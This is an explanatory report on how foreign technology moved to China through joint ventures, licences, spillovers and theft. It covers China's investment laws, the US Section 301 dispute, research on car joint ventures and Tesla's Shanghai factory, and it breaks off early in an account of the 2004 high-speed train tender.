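# Technology transfer and intellectual property loss in China: evidence from joint ventures, foreign factories and chip sales

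## How foreign firms entered China and how technology can move

Technology transfer is the movement of usable technical knowledge from one firm or country to another, whether the owner sells or teaches it or someone else observes or steals it. China has acquired foreign technology in all these ways since 1979, when it first allowed foreign companies to invest legally. The companies came for cheap labour and later for customers. The Chinese government wanted their technology and wrote that aim into its investment laws. In several industries, including high-speed trains and wind turbines, Chinese firms later competed with the companies that had taught them. The US and Chinese governments disagree about how much of the technology was transferred against its owners' will. Both sides in the current argument over selling advanced AI chips to China draw on that history.

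### Four forms of entry

A joint venture is a company that a foreign firm and a Chinese firm own together. The foreign firm typically provides designs, machines and a brand, while the Chinese firm provides land and staff and deals with officials. Both owners appoint directors and managers, so the Chinese partner helps decide what to make and how, and its engineers can watch the production line every day. However, they see only what the foreign firm chose to put into the venture, which may be an older model.

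A wholly foreign-owned company has no Chinese shareholder, so the parent decides who sees the technical drawings and can keep sensitive steps at home. Local firms still learn from it indirectly, when employees leave for a rival or when suppliers have to meet the parent's standards to win its orders. In *Re-Innovation Nation*, the political scientist John Minnich (2022) assumes that foreign firms prefer this form where they are allowed to choose it, because it gives them control and some protection against leaks. Foreign firms do sometimes seek a Chinese partner for help with the local market.

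A foreign firm can also sell a licence or a machine to a Chinese buyer without setting up in China. A licence gives the buyer the right to use a method, often with drawings and some training. A buyer who gets only the machine can learn to run it and, with effort, to repair it or take it apart, but will find it much harder to work out how the maker designed it or produced the parts to the right tolerance.

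The fourth form is contract manufacturing, in which a client keeps the brand and the design but has another firm make the product. The client often has to teach the manufacturer how to meet its standards. Clients have passed on troubleshooting methods, supply-chain management and ways of scaling up production, according to *Contract Manufacturing and Technology Transfer Risks*, a brief from the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute that is wary of Beijing. The brief also says that almost no research has examined contract manufacturers as a channel for technology, because most attention went to theft and joint ventures.

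### Patents, trade secrets and know-how

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to use an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years, in return for publishing how it works. The right applies only in the country that granted it, so a firm that never filed for a patent in China cannot stop a Chinese firm from using the published invention there.

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret, such as source code or a chemical recipe. It has no expiry date, but it is easily lost. A thief can copy a file in seconds, and a court can punish the thief but cannot easily make the information secret again.

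Know-how is practical knowledge of how to make something well, mostly unwritten and learned by doing. Two factories with the same machines and drawings can differ widely in how much of their output works, because of people who know which setting drifts in humid weather, or what a bad batch looks like an hour before the instruments show it. Know-how is the hardest kind of knowledge to copy because no document holds all of it, so the copyist needs people who have done the work and time on a running line. It is also the hardest to protect, because engineers carry it in their memory and a company that wants good products from a Chinese factory has to share some of it deliberately. The Jamestown Foundation notes that these flows leave no paper trail. This skews the evidence, because court files record stolen code in detail while years of training may leave no record.

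### Four routes

The Chinese government's white paper of September 2018, which appeared in China Daily's *The facts and China's position on China-US trade friction* (2018), lists three ways in which foreign firms collect the agreed price for technology they transfer under a paid contract: a one-off payment or a discounted stake in a company, a margin inside the price of equipment and parts, or a licence fee.

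Under a technology-for-market-access policy, the Chinese government lets a foreign firm sell or produce in China only if the firm shares technology. Economists call this "quid pro quo". The US government uses the term "forced technology transfer", which also covers informal pressure.

A spillover is knowledge that reaches firms that did not pay for it. The founder of Luxshare, now a large Chinese electronics manufacturer, once worked for the Taiwanese contract manufacturer Foxconn. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Foxconn provided half of Luxshare's operating revenue from 2007 to 2010, and Luxshare later took over some of Foxconn's work for Apple.

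Theft means taking protected information without permission, by breaking into a network, paying an insider or walking out with files.

Real cases often mix these channels. When a joint venture is the only way a foreign firm can enter an industry, the contract is both a paid deal and a condition of market access. An engineer who changes employers and brings ten years of experience produces a spillover, but if the engineer also takes the old employer's files, that is theft. The new employer may gain about as much either way, and the experience may well be worth more than the files.

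### The rules from 1979 to 2001

Chinese law had no mechanism for foreign investment before 1979, and the 1978 constitution seemed to rule it out, according to L. Crawford Brickley's legal survey for foreign investors. The National People's Congress changed this with the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Chinese-Foreign Equity Joint Ventures* (1979). Under the law as revised in 1990, the foreign partner should generally hold at least 25 percent of the capital. The law itself set no maximum share; maximums were set separately, industry by industry. Officials had to approve every venture. Any technology that the foreign partner contributed had to be "really advanced technology and equipment that suit China's needs", and a partner that deliberately supplied outdated technology owed compensation.

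The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Foreign-Capital Enterprises* (1986) allowed full foreign ownership, but required such companies to use advanced technology or export all or most of their output. A firm could therefore employ Chinese workers and leave its best technology at home if it exported most of what it made, but it had to bring advanced technology if it wanted to sell mainly to Chinese customers. This duty to bring technology into China was weaker than a duty to give it to a Chinese company.

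China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and pledged to stop making market access depend on technology transfer. It had already begun to change its laws by then, and on 31 October 2000 the standing committee of the National People's Congress revised the 1986 law on wholly foreign-owned companies. The later *Law of the People's Republic of China on Wholly Foreign-owned Enterprises* (2016) only "encourages" companies that export or are technologically advanced. Revised implementing rules, published by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), let any wholly foreign-owned company sell in the Chinese market.

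*Preferential Liberalization*, by Liang, Lovely and Zhang (2023), describes how the main form of entry shifted in these years from the joint venture to the wholly foreign-owned company. China fully opened 112 of 424 industries in 2002, according to *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, a set of research slides. Ownership caps remained elsewhere, including the rule that a foreign carmaker could own no more than half of a Chinese car plant. The slides also record a disagreement about whether China's policies broke WTO rules. The economist Lee Branstetter held that China designed the policies to force foreign multinationals to hand over technology, while Nicholas Lardy and Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute held that the policies violated no WTO rule. Both views could be right, because a rule can put firms under heavy pressure without breaching a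 treaty.

### Minnich's count of technology-for-market-access policies

The pledge did not end the practice. Minnich counted 53 such policies in force in 2002 and 339 in 2012, more than six times as many. Industries he classed as strategic accounted for 85 percent of the increase.

To make the count, he went through more than 500 pages of Chinese regulations from 1995 to 2015, looking for three kinds of rule. The first was limits on foreign ownership, including compulsory joint ventures. He found 237 of these, covering 92 of 420 industries, in eight editions of the government's catalogue for foreign investment. The second was local content rules, which require a product to contain a certain share of Chinese-made parts. He searched a legal database for the standard phrases, read the 148 policies it returned and kept 30. The third was preference in government purchasing. He used just the Indigenous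 Innovation Catalogue of 2009 for this, because it was the only document he knew of that discriminated explicitly.

He identified strategic industries mainly by worldwide corporate research spending, and added basic infrastructure and a US list of critical materials. That gave 129 industries, a little under a third of the total. He avoided China's own lists because using them would have made the argument circular, but the result held when he reran the analysis with Chinese priority lists.

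The sixfold increase is in the number of formal central rules and does not measure how much technology moved. The count gives a purchasing preference the same weight as a compulsory joint venture, and much of the rise after 2009 comes from a single purchasing catalogue, which China cancelled in 2015. Compulsory joint ventures increased less, from 27 in the years 2002 to 2006 to 48 in 2007. The count also leaves out local rules and all informal pressure, which Minnich thought impossible to measure systematically. Actual pressure could therefore have grown by more or less than sixfold.

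From 2001 to 2008, China had on average nine such policies in force in rail equipment, five in cars and none in integrated circuits, although the government clearly cared about chips. Minnich attributes the gap to bargaining power. Foreign train and car makers wanted Chinese buyers, while foreign chip firms used China largely to process parts for export. China needed the jobs and the access to overseas customers more than those chip firms needed China. Market size does not explain the gap, because China's share of world imports, excluding goods imported for processing and re-export, was about the same in chips as in rail equipment and larger than in cars. Minnich kept the bargaining power explanation in the version that a journal accepted in 2025.

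### The dispute over "forced" transfer

American complaints are older than the trade war. In the late 1990s a US Commerce Department study, *Technology Transfer to China*, was already looking into reports that American firms were "forced" to trade technology for access to the market. The formal case came in March 2018, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US government to act against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and a burden on American commerce. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had held one public hearing and received about 70 written submissions. It made four findings:

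- China used ownership limits and administrative approvals to require or pressure American companies to transfer technology.
- Its licensing rules imposed terms that favoured the Chinese recipient.
- The state directed Chinese companies to buy American firms for their technology.
- The state conducted or supported break-ins to company networks to take trade secrets.

Tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods followed that year, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report on China's Policies and Practices*.

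Beijing rejected all of it. The white paper in China Daily argued that foreign firms had signed contracts voluntarily, often to keep earning from ageing technology a little longer, and had made large profits. It said the government had never had policies or practices that forced foreign firms to transfer technology. Chinese officials add, in Cai and Elmer's newspaper article *Is the US right to cry foul about forced technology transfer*, that a company which felt coerced could have stayed away.

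The argument from contracts is partly right. Boards of large multinationals made these decisions with good lawyers, and many of the companies made money. But firms that would all have preferred to keep their technology could each have had reason to share it, because a carmaker that refused the terms would have left the market to a rival that accepted them. The argument also does not apply to the fourth finding, which concerns break-ins to company networks, because companies do not consent to those. The white paper called the accusation of theft unfounded.

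In January 2020, China signed a trade agreement with the United States that included a chapter on technology transfer. Its Foreign Investment Law took effect the same month, replacing the laws of 1979 and 1986. The law bars officials from forcing technology transfer "by administrative means" and requires them to keep foreign firms' business secrets confidential. The State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) cites these provisions as proof that China prohibits forced transfer. The ban applies to officials, and it is less clear whether it covers a state-owned customer that makes technology transfer a condition of a purchase, although the implementing regulations prohibit forced transfer in any form.

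USTR's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* (2024) gave the tariffs some credit for the new laws and for the end of joint venture requirements in certain sectors. But it called China's measures superficial and found that attempts to acquire foreign technology had become more aggressive, especially through network break-ins. It reported that since January 2018, US prosecutors had indicted at least 31 people and companies that the Chinese government had directed or supported in obtaining intellectual property. USTR was reviewing its own tariffs and recommended keeping them, so its review, like the Chinese white papers, comes from a party to the dispute.

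By October 2025 the positions had partly reversed. After reports that the European Union might require Chinese companies to hand over technology to operate in Europe, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China firmly opposed forced transfers that violate WTO rules (Zhao, *China says it opposes forced tech transfers*, 2025).

### Three questions for each case

Technology can move as a patent licence, a set of drawings, a stolen file or a trained workforce, and a firm can obtain one of these without the others. A Chinese company's gain also need not equal the foreign company's loss. For example, a supplier may learn a great deal while its client earns record profits, and a thief may use stolen code to ruin its owner while barely understanding how the code works.

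The route by which technology moved determines who could have prevented the transfer. A company can refuse a contract or guard its servers, but it has little power over an ownership rule and none over where its former employees choose to work.

The hardest of the three questions is what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can observe this counterfactual. A Chinese firm that learned from a foreign partner might have bought the same knowledge from a competitor, hired the engineers, or worked it out a few years later. The foreign firm might have kept its lead, or it might have lost the Chinese market to a less cautious rival. The best available evidence usually comes from a comparison with an industry that was not under the same rule, a firm that had no foreign partner, or the same firm before and after.

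## Cars: compulsory joint ventures, then Tesla's own factory

For almost three decades, foreign companies could build cars in China only through joint ventures, and could own no more than half of each one. Some Chinese carmakers had a foreign partner under this rule and others did not, so economists can compare the two groups. In 2018 the government made an exception for Tesla and let it build a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner. People arguing over chip sales now cite Tesla as an analogy, though they also disagree about what happened in Tesla's case.

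### From imported kits to the 1994 policy

China built only 2,600 passenger cars in 1978. The idea of a joint venture came from Thomas Murphy, the head of the American carmaker General Motors (GM), who suggested it to Chinese officials in October of that year. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, supported it, but GM's board rejected the investment, and the company did not enter China until 1997. This account comes from *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of what Chinese carmakers learned from their foreign partners.

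American Motors, which made the Jeep, signed the first car joint venture in 1983 after four years of talks, and Volkswagen followed in 1984. The early ventures did little more than assemble "knockdown kits" containing every part of a car, which taught workers how to put a car together but not how to design one or make its engine. China charged a tariff of 180 to 220 percent on finished cars and less on parts, so importing kits was cheaper. Foreign carmakers made money on kits for outdated models. With few competitors in China, they had little reason to bring anything better, and no rule specified how they should transfer technology.

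The government's Automotive Industry Development Policy of 1994 banned kit assembly and rewarded joint ventures for using Chinese-made parts. It also required them to set up research centres where local engineers would help develop cars, and it capped the foreign share at 50 percent. The Chinese partners were all state-owned companies, so their half of the shares gave the government a strong say in which models a venture built and where it bought its parts.

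The cap was less harsh than it sounds. In the four ventures that Bai and colleagues list from before 1994, the foreign partner held between 30 and 50 percent, and in later ventures it almost always held exactly 50. They suggest that a lower cap might have led foreign carmakers to keep their newer models at home or stay out of China.

Even with these rules, knowledge moved slowly. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes transfer in the car ventures as typically continuing for years after the foreign firm arrived. Its model predicts more transfer where the partners give more weight to the future, and it offers Volkswagen's long alliance with the Shanghai carmaker SAIC as an example. Foreign firms could gain a great deal in return. A venture between Hyundai and a Beijing state company supplied most of Beijing's taxis between 2004 and 2015, around 80,000 cars.

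For a long time the state partners hardly made any cars of their own. SAIC launched its Roewe brand in 2006, more than twenty years after it partnered with Volkswagen. First Auto Works (FAW), a partner of both Volkswagen and Toyota, launched its Besturn brand the same year, and Dongfeng released its first own-brand model in 2009. By then China was the world's largest car market, and the joint ventures dominated it. They still had about 79 percent of sales in 2014.

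China lifted the cap on foreign ownership in 2022. Many observers saw this as a victory for foreign carmakers, according to *How Much Do China's Joint Venture Requirements Promote Knowledge Transfers*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. But the change came late, because the market was already moving to electric cars, about which the foreign partners had much less to teach.

### How to tell whether a partner learned

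Researchers cannot compare a Chinese carmaker's quality before and after it gained a foreign partner, because the state companies had no cars of their own beforehand. Simply comparing companies with and without foreign partners could also mislead, since those with partners were all state-owned and might have developed differently anyway.

Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by using data from J.D. Power, a market research company that surveys new car owners. The data cover 2001 to 2014 and models that account for over 90 percent of sales. In 2014, J.D. Power surveyed 18,884 owners, about 110 for each model. One survey counts the problems that owners report in the first 90 days, from an engine that will not start to a broken cup holder. The other measures their satisfaction with features such as the gear change or the seats. Together the two surveys give nineteen measures of quality.

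The average number of problems per 100 cars fell in every group:

| Maker of the car | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese partners' own brands | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

The partners started well behind the independent Chinese firms and finished slightly ahead of them. This is weak evidence that the joint ventures helped, because the early averages rest on very few models. In 2003 the surveys covered just four from partner companies and four from independent ones.

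The researchers looked at what each car was particularly good at. The cars BMW builds in China with Brilliance have strong engines, and those Toyota builds with FAW use little fuel. If the Chinese companies learn from their ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have better engines than their general quality would suggest, and FAW's own cars should use unusually little fuel. In 2014 one pair of models fitted this idea. Brilliance's H320 did better on its engine than on its interior, like the BMW, while FAW's Besturn X80 had the better interior, like the Toyota.

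To test this across the industry, the researchers took each model's score on a given measure and subtracted the model's overall quality that year and the average score for that measure among similar cars, since a large SUV will have a more powerful engine than a small saloon whoever builds it. The remainder was the model's relative strength or weakness on that measure. They then paired every Chinese brand's model with every joint venture model on sale in the same year, which gave 13,946 pairs, including 723 from companies that were partners.

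Chinese partners' own models resembled their joint ventures' models. When a joint venture model scored one standard deviation (a unit for how widely scores spread) higher on a given measure, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did. For two models in the same class from a single joint venture, the figure was 0.584, about six times as large.

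### Rival explanations and channels

Learning may not explain the resemblance, since a Chinese firm that was good at engines might have chosen a partner with the same strength. This is unlikely for the older ventures, because their Chinese partners had almost no experience with passenger cars, and politics and accident played a large part in the choice. In November 1978 a Chinese minister travelled to Germany to court Daimler-Benz, noticed that most cars on the street were Volkswagens, and made an unplanned trip of some 500 kilometres to Volkswagen's headquarters. That visit led to the Shanghai venture.

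Bai and colleagues therefore split the ventures by age. The effect rose to 0.145 for ventures formed before 2000 and was about zero for later ones. It was also concentrated in ventures more than ten years old, as one would expect if learning takes time. This somewhat weakens the BMW example, because BMW and Brilliance formed their venture after 2000, in the group where the study found no effect on average.

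The other explanations did not fare well:

- Location mattered somewhat, but partners' cars resembled each other even when the factories were in different provinces (0.080, against 0.114 in the same province).
- Partners were not chasing the same customers. Joint venture cars cost considerably more, and buyers seldom considered both.
- A Chinese firm might have invested in engines because buyers associated it with BMW. Yet resemblance was no stronger where more buyers knew of the partnership. In the researchers' surveys 74 percent recognised the one between BMW and Brilliance, and only 7 percent the one between Peugeot's parent company and the carmaker Changan.
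- Patent deals were too rare to matter. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture.

As a further check, the researchers assigned partners at random 300 times to see how often chance produced an equally large effect. This happened in 3 percent of cases when they shuffled individual models and in 8 percent when they shuffled whole companies, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The result is still more likely than not to be real, but the industry has too few companies for high confidence.

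Staff appear to have carried a good part of the knowledge. The researchers collected the careers of 52,898 people from the Chinese version of LinkedIn and found 617 who had moved from a joint venture to a Chinese carmaker. About 27 percent of these moves were to the venture's own Chinese partner, compared with the 9 percent expected if people had moved at random. Pairs of models from partnered firms also had more suppliers in common, 12 on average compared with 5.4 for other pairs. The researchers estimate that staff moves account for 34 percent of the effect and shared suppliers for 14 percent. These are correlations in incomplete data, since many factory workers have no LinkedIn profile and the supplier records are thin before 2012. Still, we would expect these results if much of the knowledge was know-how.

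### What the 8.3 percent figure measures

The study's best-known finding is that joint ownership contributed 8.3 percent of the quality improvement in the partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) repeat the figure in the *American Economic Review* version and specify that it is "relative to nonaffiliated domestic models", meaning the cars of Chinese firms without a foreign partner.

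In 2001 the partners' cars had 498 problems per 100 cars, 319 more than the joint venture cars' average of 179 over the whole period. The researchers assumed that the partners closed 9.8 percent of this gap through their ventures, the same fraction as for particular strengths. That comes to 31 problems per 100 cars, or 8.3 percent of the partners' total improvement of 375.

A reduction of 31 problems per 100 cars is about one fewer problem for every three cars. Without it, the partners' cars would have had about 154 problems per 100 in 2014 instead of 123, so the effect on the finished cars was larger than 8.3 percent. But the estimate of 31 depends heavily on which quality gap is used. By 2014 the partners' cars had only 28 more problems per 100 than the joint ventures' cars, and 9.8 percent of 28 is less than 3.

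A bigger limitation is that the comparison leaves out whatever both groups of Chinese carmakers learned from the foreign companies. Of the people who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, almost three quarters went to one that was not the venture's partner. A parts maker that learned to meet Volkswagen's standards could sell to anyone, and the 1994 policy had pushed the ventures to buy from such firms. The 8.3 percent measures only the extra benefit of being the partner, so the policy as a whole may have done much more for the industry.

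The ownership rule may also have led to less technology transfer than allowing full foreign ownership would have. Foreign carmakers with full ownership might have brought newer technology, because they would have worried less about losing control of it. Bai and colleagues say that they cannot tell what would have happened without the policy, and that they did not measure its cost to foreign firms. Duarte, who summarised the study for Harvard, called the gains "relatively modest" and took them as a reason to doubt that such policies are essential. That doubt seems fair for the ownership rule, but it is harder to defend for the whole package, which also included demands for local parts and research centres.

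### Why the state partners did not win

A joint venture can also give the Chinese partner a reason not to compete. A state company that owns half of a Volkswagen venture earns money on every Volkswagen the venture sells. A good car under the state company's own brand would take some of those sales, an effect economists call cannibalisation.

Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, used China's introduction of fuel economy standards to test whether joint ventures helped Chinese carmakers adopt better technology. Carmakers could meet the standards by improving their technology or by making lower-quality cars. Firms with joint ventures had the easiest access to foreign engineering, yet they reduced the quality and price of their cars relative to firms without them. Howell describes the joint venture requirement as a policy "that backfired".

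This contradicts Bai and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their method removes each car's overall quality before measuring resemblance, so it can detect that Brilliance picked up BMW's strength in engines, but not whether Brilliance tried less hard in general. A company can learn from its partner and still have little reason to use what it has learned. The table of problems per 100 cars suggests that the partners caught up on reliability by 2014, regardless of how they responded to the fuel standards, but reliability alone is not enough to sell cars.

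Arthur Kroeber, founder of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, is blunter, saying in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating* that the joint venture strategy "failed massively". By his account, foreign partners supplied the designs and technology for 25 years while the Chinese partners lived on the dividends. This is convincing about who made the profits and led the market, but it understates the learning that took place, given how far the quality gap had closed. Nam (2014), in *Learning through the international joint venture*, takes a position in between, describing partial success where the partners start with a large technological gap between them.

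Most of the Chinese companies that later beat the foreign carmakers did not come out of joint ventures. BYD, a battery maker, bought a small local carmaker in January 2003, a few months before Tesla was founded. It mainly wanted the carmaker's licences, according to *Is Tesla China's Catfish?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnected. Geely, another private company, also had no joint venture in the years that Bai and colleagues studied. It got much of its foreign technology by buying the Swedish carmaker Volvo in 2010.

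BYD and Geely show that a Chinese carmaker did not need a compulsory joint venture to succeed, but both may still have benefited from other companies' ventures. They could hire workers and buy from suppliers that foreign carmakers had helped to train, and Geely had a factory in Shanghai, home to two large joint ventures. Nobody has measured how much BYD would have achieved if Volkswagen and GM had not been in China.

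BYD also benefited from protection against foreign competition. According to *Why China Succeeds* (2026), official conditions for battery makers in effect reserved the Chinese market for domestic firms from 2015 to 2019, keeping out Panasonic of Japan and the big South Korean producers. When China dropped its list of approved makers in June 2019, the Korean companies returned but could no longer dislodge their Chinese competitors. This was nearly the opposite of trading market access for technology, since the foreign firms got no access and China asked them for nothing. Copenhagen Business School's *Chinese EV giants challenge global car industry* reports on research by Lindsay Whitfield and Tobias Wuttke, who attribute the success of BYD and the battery maker CATL to a combination of technical knowledge, good organisation, capital, customers and strong local suppliers.

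### Tesla in Shanghai

Kroeber says China had never approved a wholly foreign-owned car company before Tesla. Officials also approved the factory very quickly, and in 2019 Premier Li Keqiang offered Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the Chinese equivalent of a green card, according to Quartz's *Tesla needs China, but China also needs Tesla*. The conditions Tesla disclosed were financial. It had to invest about 14 billion yuan in the site and, from the end of 2023, generate about 2.2 billion yuan a year in taxes, or give the land back.

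Tesla had good reasons to accept. Cars built in Shanghai would avoid the import tariff, and the government's main incentive for electric cars was a purchase subsidy for those made in China (Zhang, Burke and Wang, 2024). The factory started production in 2019, and by March 2020 Tesla was selling more than 10,000 Chinese-made Model 3 cars a month.

China wanted competition in return. Quartz reports that the country had around 450 electric car companies, only a handful of which sold cars, and that officials saw Tesla as a "catfish". In the Chinese business saying, a catfish makes the sluggish fish in its tank swim for their lives. So the government expected Chinese firms to benefit even though none would own a share or sit on the board.

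Suppliers were one route for technology transfer. Tesla bought parts locally, which helped Chinese firms mature as suppliers of electric car parts, and carmakers such as Xpeng could then buy from them. 42HOW's *Who picked whose wallet?* (2022) describes this and a training college that Tesla agreed to set up with a Shanghai university. More than 300 of Tesla's production workers had taken its courses by the autumn of 2022, and the company planned to send thousands more. These workers can take their skills to other employers, as joint venture staff did. It is unclear how many have done so, because there is no count for Tesla like the one Bai and colleagues made for the joint ventures.

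Chinese companies also learned from the cars Tesla sold. According to Kroeber, by 2019 they were good at batteries and at the software that controls a car, but terrible at designing cars people wanted to own, while Tesla's cars were status symbols. BYD and others saw what they were missing, hired car designers from Germany, and by about 2022 could compete with Tesla on quality as well as price. They didn't need leaked secrets, because anyone could buy a Tesla and study it, and Tesla had been selling imported cars in China since 2014.

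The best-known dispute over Tesla's trade secrets arose in California and did not involve the Shanghai factory. In 2019 Tesla sued a former engineer who had copied source code for its driver-assistance system to a private account before joining Xpeng's American subsidiary. The engineer admitted copying the code but denied taking it to Xpeng. Xpeng denied any wrongdoing, and Tesla and the engineer settled in 2021. Keeping the factory out of China would not have prevented this kind of loss.

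### Did Tesla cause the electric car boom?

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 1 percent of Chinese car sales in 2015 to 45 percent in 2024. In the first three weeks of November 2026 they made up 71.3 percent of retail sales, according to Gasgoo's *China's PV Retail Sales Reach 984,000* (2026). Most of the rise came after Tesla's factory opened. Kroeber concludes that Tesla "flipped the switch", but only after years of state support for the industry and its suppliers, which he estimates at $200 billion to $300 billion.

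Sales of electric cars in China would probably have recovered even without Tesla's new factory, so the timing doesn't clearly show the factory's effect. China cut its subsidies for electric cars in June 2019, and sales that year fell for the first time. Caixin's *New Tesla Plant to Charge Up China’s Electric Car Market?* (2019) described the market as "sputtering" as Tesla prepared to open. In Caixin's *Tesla Powers On as Rival Electric Vehicle Makers Scramble to Compete* (2021), some Chinese carmakers complained that the government had withdrawn subsidies too fast and let Tesla in too early.

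Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How has Tesla's entry affected China's electric vehicle market?*, come closest to measuring Tesla's own effect. They found that its entry substantially raised demand for electric cars in China and that Chinese producers benefited, except those that competed directly with Tesla or sold in richer places with a Tesla showroom. After Tesla began making cars in Shanghai, Chinese producers also lowered their prices, most of all for purely electric models. The study covers sales and prices, so it doesn't show whether anyone learned to build a better car.

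The Interconnected article rejects the catfish story. BYD had worked on cars for as long as Tesla had, and NIO, Xpeng and Li Auto, three of Tesla's best-known Chinese competitors, started in 2014 and 2015, well before the Shanghai factory opened. Around the time it opened, BYD's earnings fell by half and its car sales by 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government was trying to help BYD. The article also notes that Tesla did not have the same effect on Ford and GM, which had competed with it at home for much longer.

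Competition from Tesla plausibly helps only companies that are able to respond, and Chinese carmakers had cheap batteries, a dense network of suppliers and generous subsidies. BYD's bad year is weaker evidence, because the subsidy cut came before Tesla's Shanghai cars reached buyers and could explain much of the fall.

*Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (Hao and Li, June 2026) uses a statistical model of the car market in 79 cities to divide up the growth in the electric share between 2015 and 2024, which gives some idea of how much other causes leave for Tesla to explain. Because the causes reinforce one another, the study averages each one's contribution over every possible order of adding them. Better cars, with longer range and more power, account for about 45 percent of the growth, a wider choice of models for 15 percent, and cheaper batteries for 8 percent. The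 price of a battery pack fell from $373 to $115 per kilowatt-hour over the period.

The figure for subsidies is minus 14 percent because the government reduced them over the period, which worked against growth. The subsidies that remained in 2024 still supported the electric share, which fell by 23 to 33 percent when Hao and Li removed them from the model.

This calculation does not estimate Tesla's influence separately. If Tesla pushed Chinese firms to improve sooner, its influence could be counted under better cars and wider choice. It could also be part of the remaining 45 percent or so, which the model assigns to general market conditions and an unexplained residual. That remainder would probably include the appeal of a fashionable brand.

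Chinese firms already had batteries, factories and a decade of public funding for electric cars when Tesla built its factory there, and the government would very likely have kept supporting the industry without Tesla. Tesla probably made the boom come sooner and made the cars better. It is unclear whether it saved Chinese carmakers one year or five, because the subsidy cut, the pandemic and a rapid fall in battery prices all happened at nearly the same time.

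### Who gained and who lost

Tesla benefited from its Shanghai factory for several years. China accounted for 22 percent of Tesla's revenue in 2023, according to Interconnected, and the factory also supplies Europe, Canada and other parts of Asia. But Tesla's share of the Chinese market fell from 15 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2022 and 8 percent in the first eight months of 2023, Yahoo Finance reported. In the first nine months of 2025, Tesla ranked fifth, with 4.9 percent of sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids, according to CnEVPost's *Automakers' share of China NEV market in Sept* (2025). BYD had 26.7 percent that September. Tesla's share dropped to 2 percent in October 2025, but monthly figures fluctuate and Tesla usually sells little in October.

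Tesla's Shanghai factory sold 85,729 cars in November 2026, including exports, 1.1 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to The News International's *Tesla’s November China-made EV sales fall 1.1% despite monthly recovery* (2026). Leapmotor, a Chinese company little known abroad when Tesla arrived, delivered 111,823 cars worldwide that month, 59 percent more than a year earlier, according to Zhang's state newspaper report, *China’s NEV makers report strong retail sales in November* (2026).

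The other foreign carmakers have lost more ground. Joint ventures sold about four in five cars in China in 2014. *Chinese Automobile Brands Maintain Growth Momentum in October, BYD's Sales Slow* (Luo, 2025) reports that Chinese brands had 65 percent of retail sales in the first ten months of 2025. Volkswagen, GM and the others had no say in whether Tesla built its factory, but they had to compete with the Chinese companies it helped improve.

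"In this game, one American company gets to win," a former Tesla executive told the journalist Patrick McGee for his book *Apple in China*. The executive said that company does not care if its American competitors lose, and may even prefer it, while on the other side "all the Chinese companies win". *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark because its economic model of joint ventures rests on the same idea.

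The first half of this claim fits the evidence well, but the second half goes too far. Hu and colleagues found that Tesla's closest Chinese competitors gained nothing from its arrival, and many of the 450 electric car companies never sold a car. Tesla's falling market share also doesn't prove that the factory was a mistake for Tesla. Without it, Tesla would have had to sell imported cars, subject to a tariff, in competition with BYD, which already had its batteries and subsidies.

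## High-speed trains: technology bought through a single state customer

Foreign carmakers in China sold to millions of private buyers, and the government set their terms mainly through ownership caps and industry rules. High-speed trains had only one buyer, the Ministry of Railways, which also planned the lines and ran the trains, so a foreign company that refused its terms could not sell its trains in China. From 2004 the ministry bought trains from Kawasaki Heavy Industries of Japan, Siemens of Germany, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada, on condition that they taught Chinese factories to build the trains. Ten years later Chinese train makers were competing with these companies for orders abroad.

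### The tender of June 2004

Chinese engineers had already developed a fast train, the China Star, under a ministry programme worth 130 million yuan. It had a top speed of 270 km/h but suffered from faults and high costs. Experts at a forum in 2003 found "a significant gap" between it and foreign trains, according to *Railroaded into a Fast-Train Technology Trap*, a ChinaFile report by a journalist at the Chinese magazine Caixin. Liu Zhijun, who had become railway minister that March, dropped the project and turned to foreign technology. One person at the forum said that Liu had invited the experts he needed and that the choice was political.

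The ministry opened bidding on 17 June 2004 for trains that could run at 200 km/h. Barrett (2014), in *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, lists the conditions, drawing mostly on Chinese state media. A foreign bidder had to sign a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer in advance. It had to hand over its key technology, including later improvements, and the Chinese partner had to be able to continue without the bidder afterwards. The trains would carry a Chinese brand. The Chinese partners belonged to CSR and CNR, the two large state-owned train makers.

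| Foreign company | Chinese manufacturer | First orders | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardier | Its joint venture with CSR in Qingdao | 40 trains, 2004 and after | 200 km/h |
| Alstom | Changchun (CNR) | 60 trains, 2004 | 200 km/h |
| Kawasaki | Sifang (CSR) | 60 trains, 2004 | 200 km/h |
| Siemens | Tangshan (CNR) | 60 trains, 2005 | 300 km/h |

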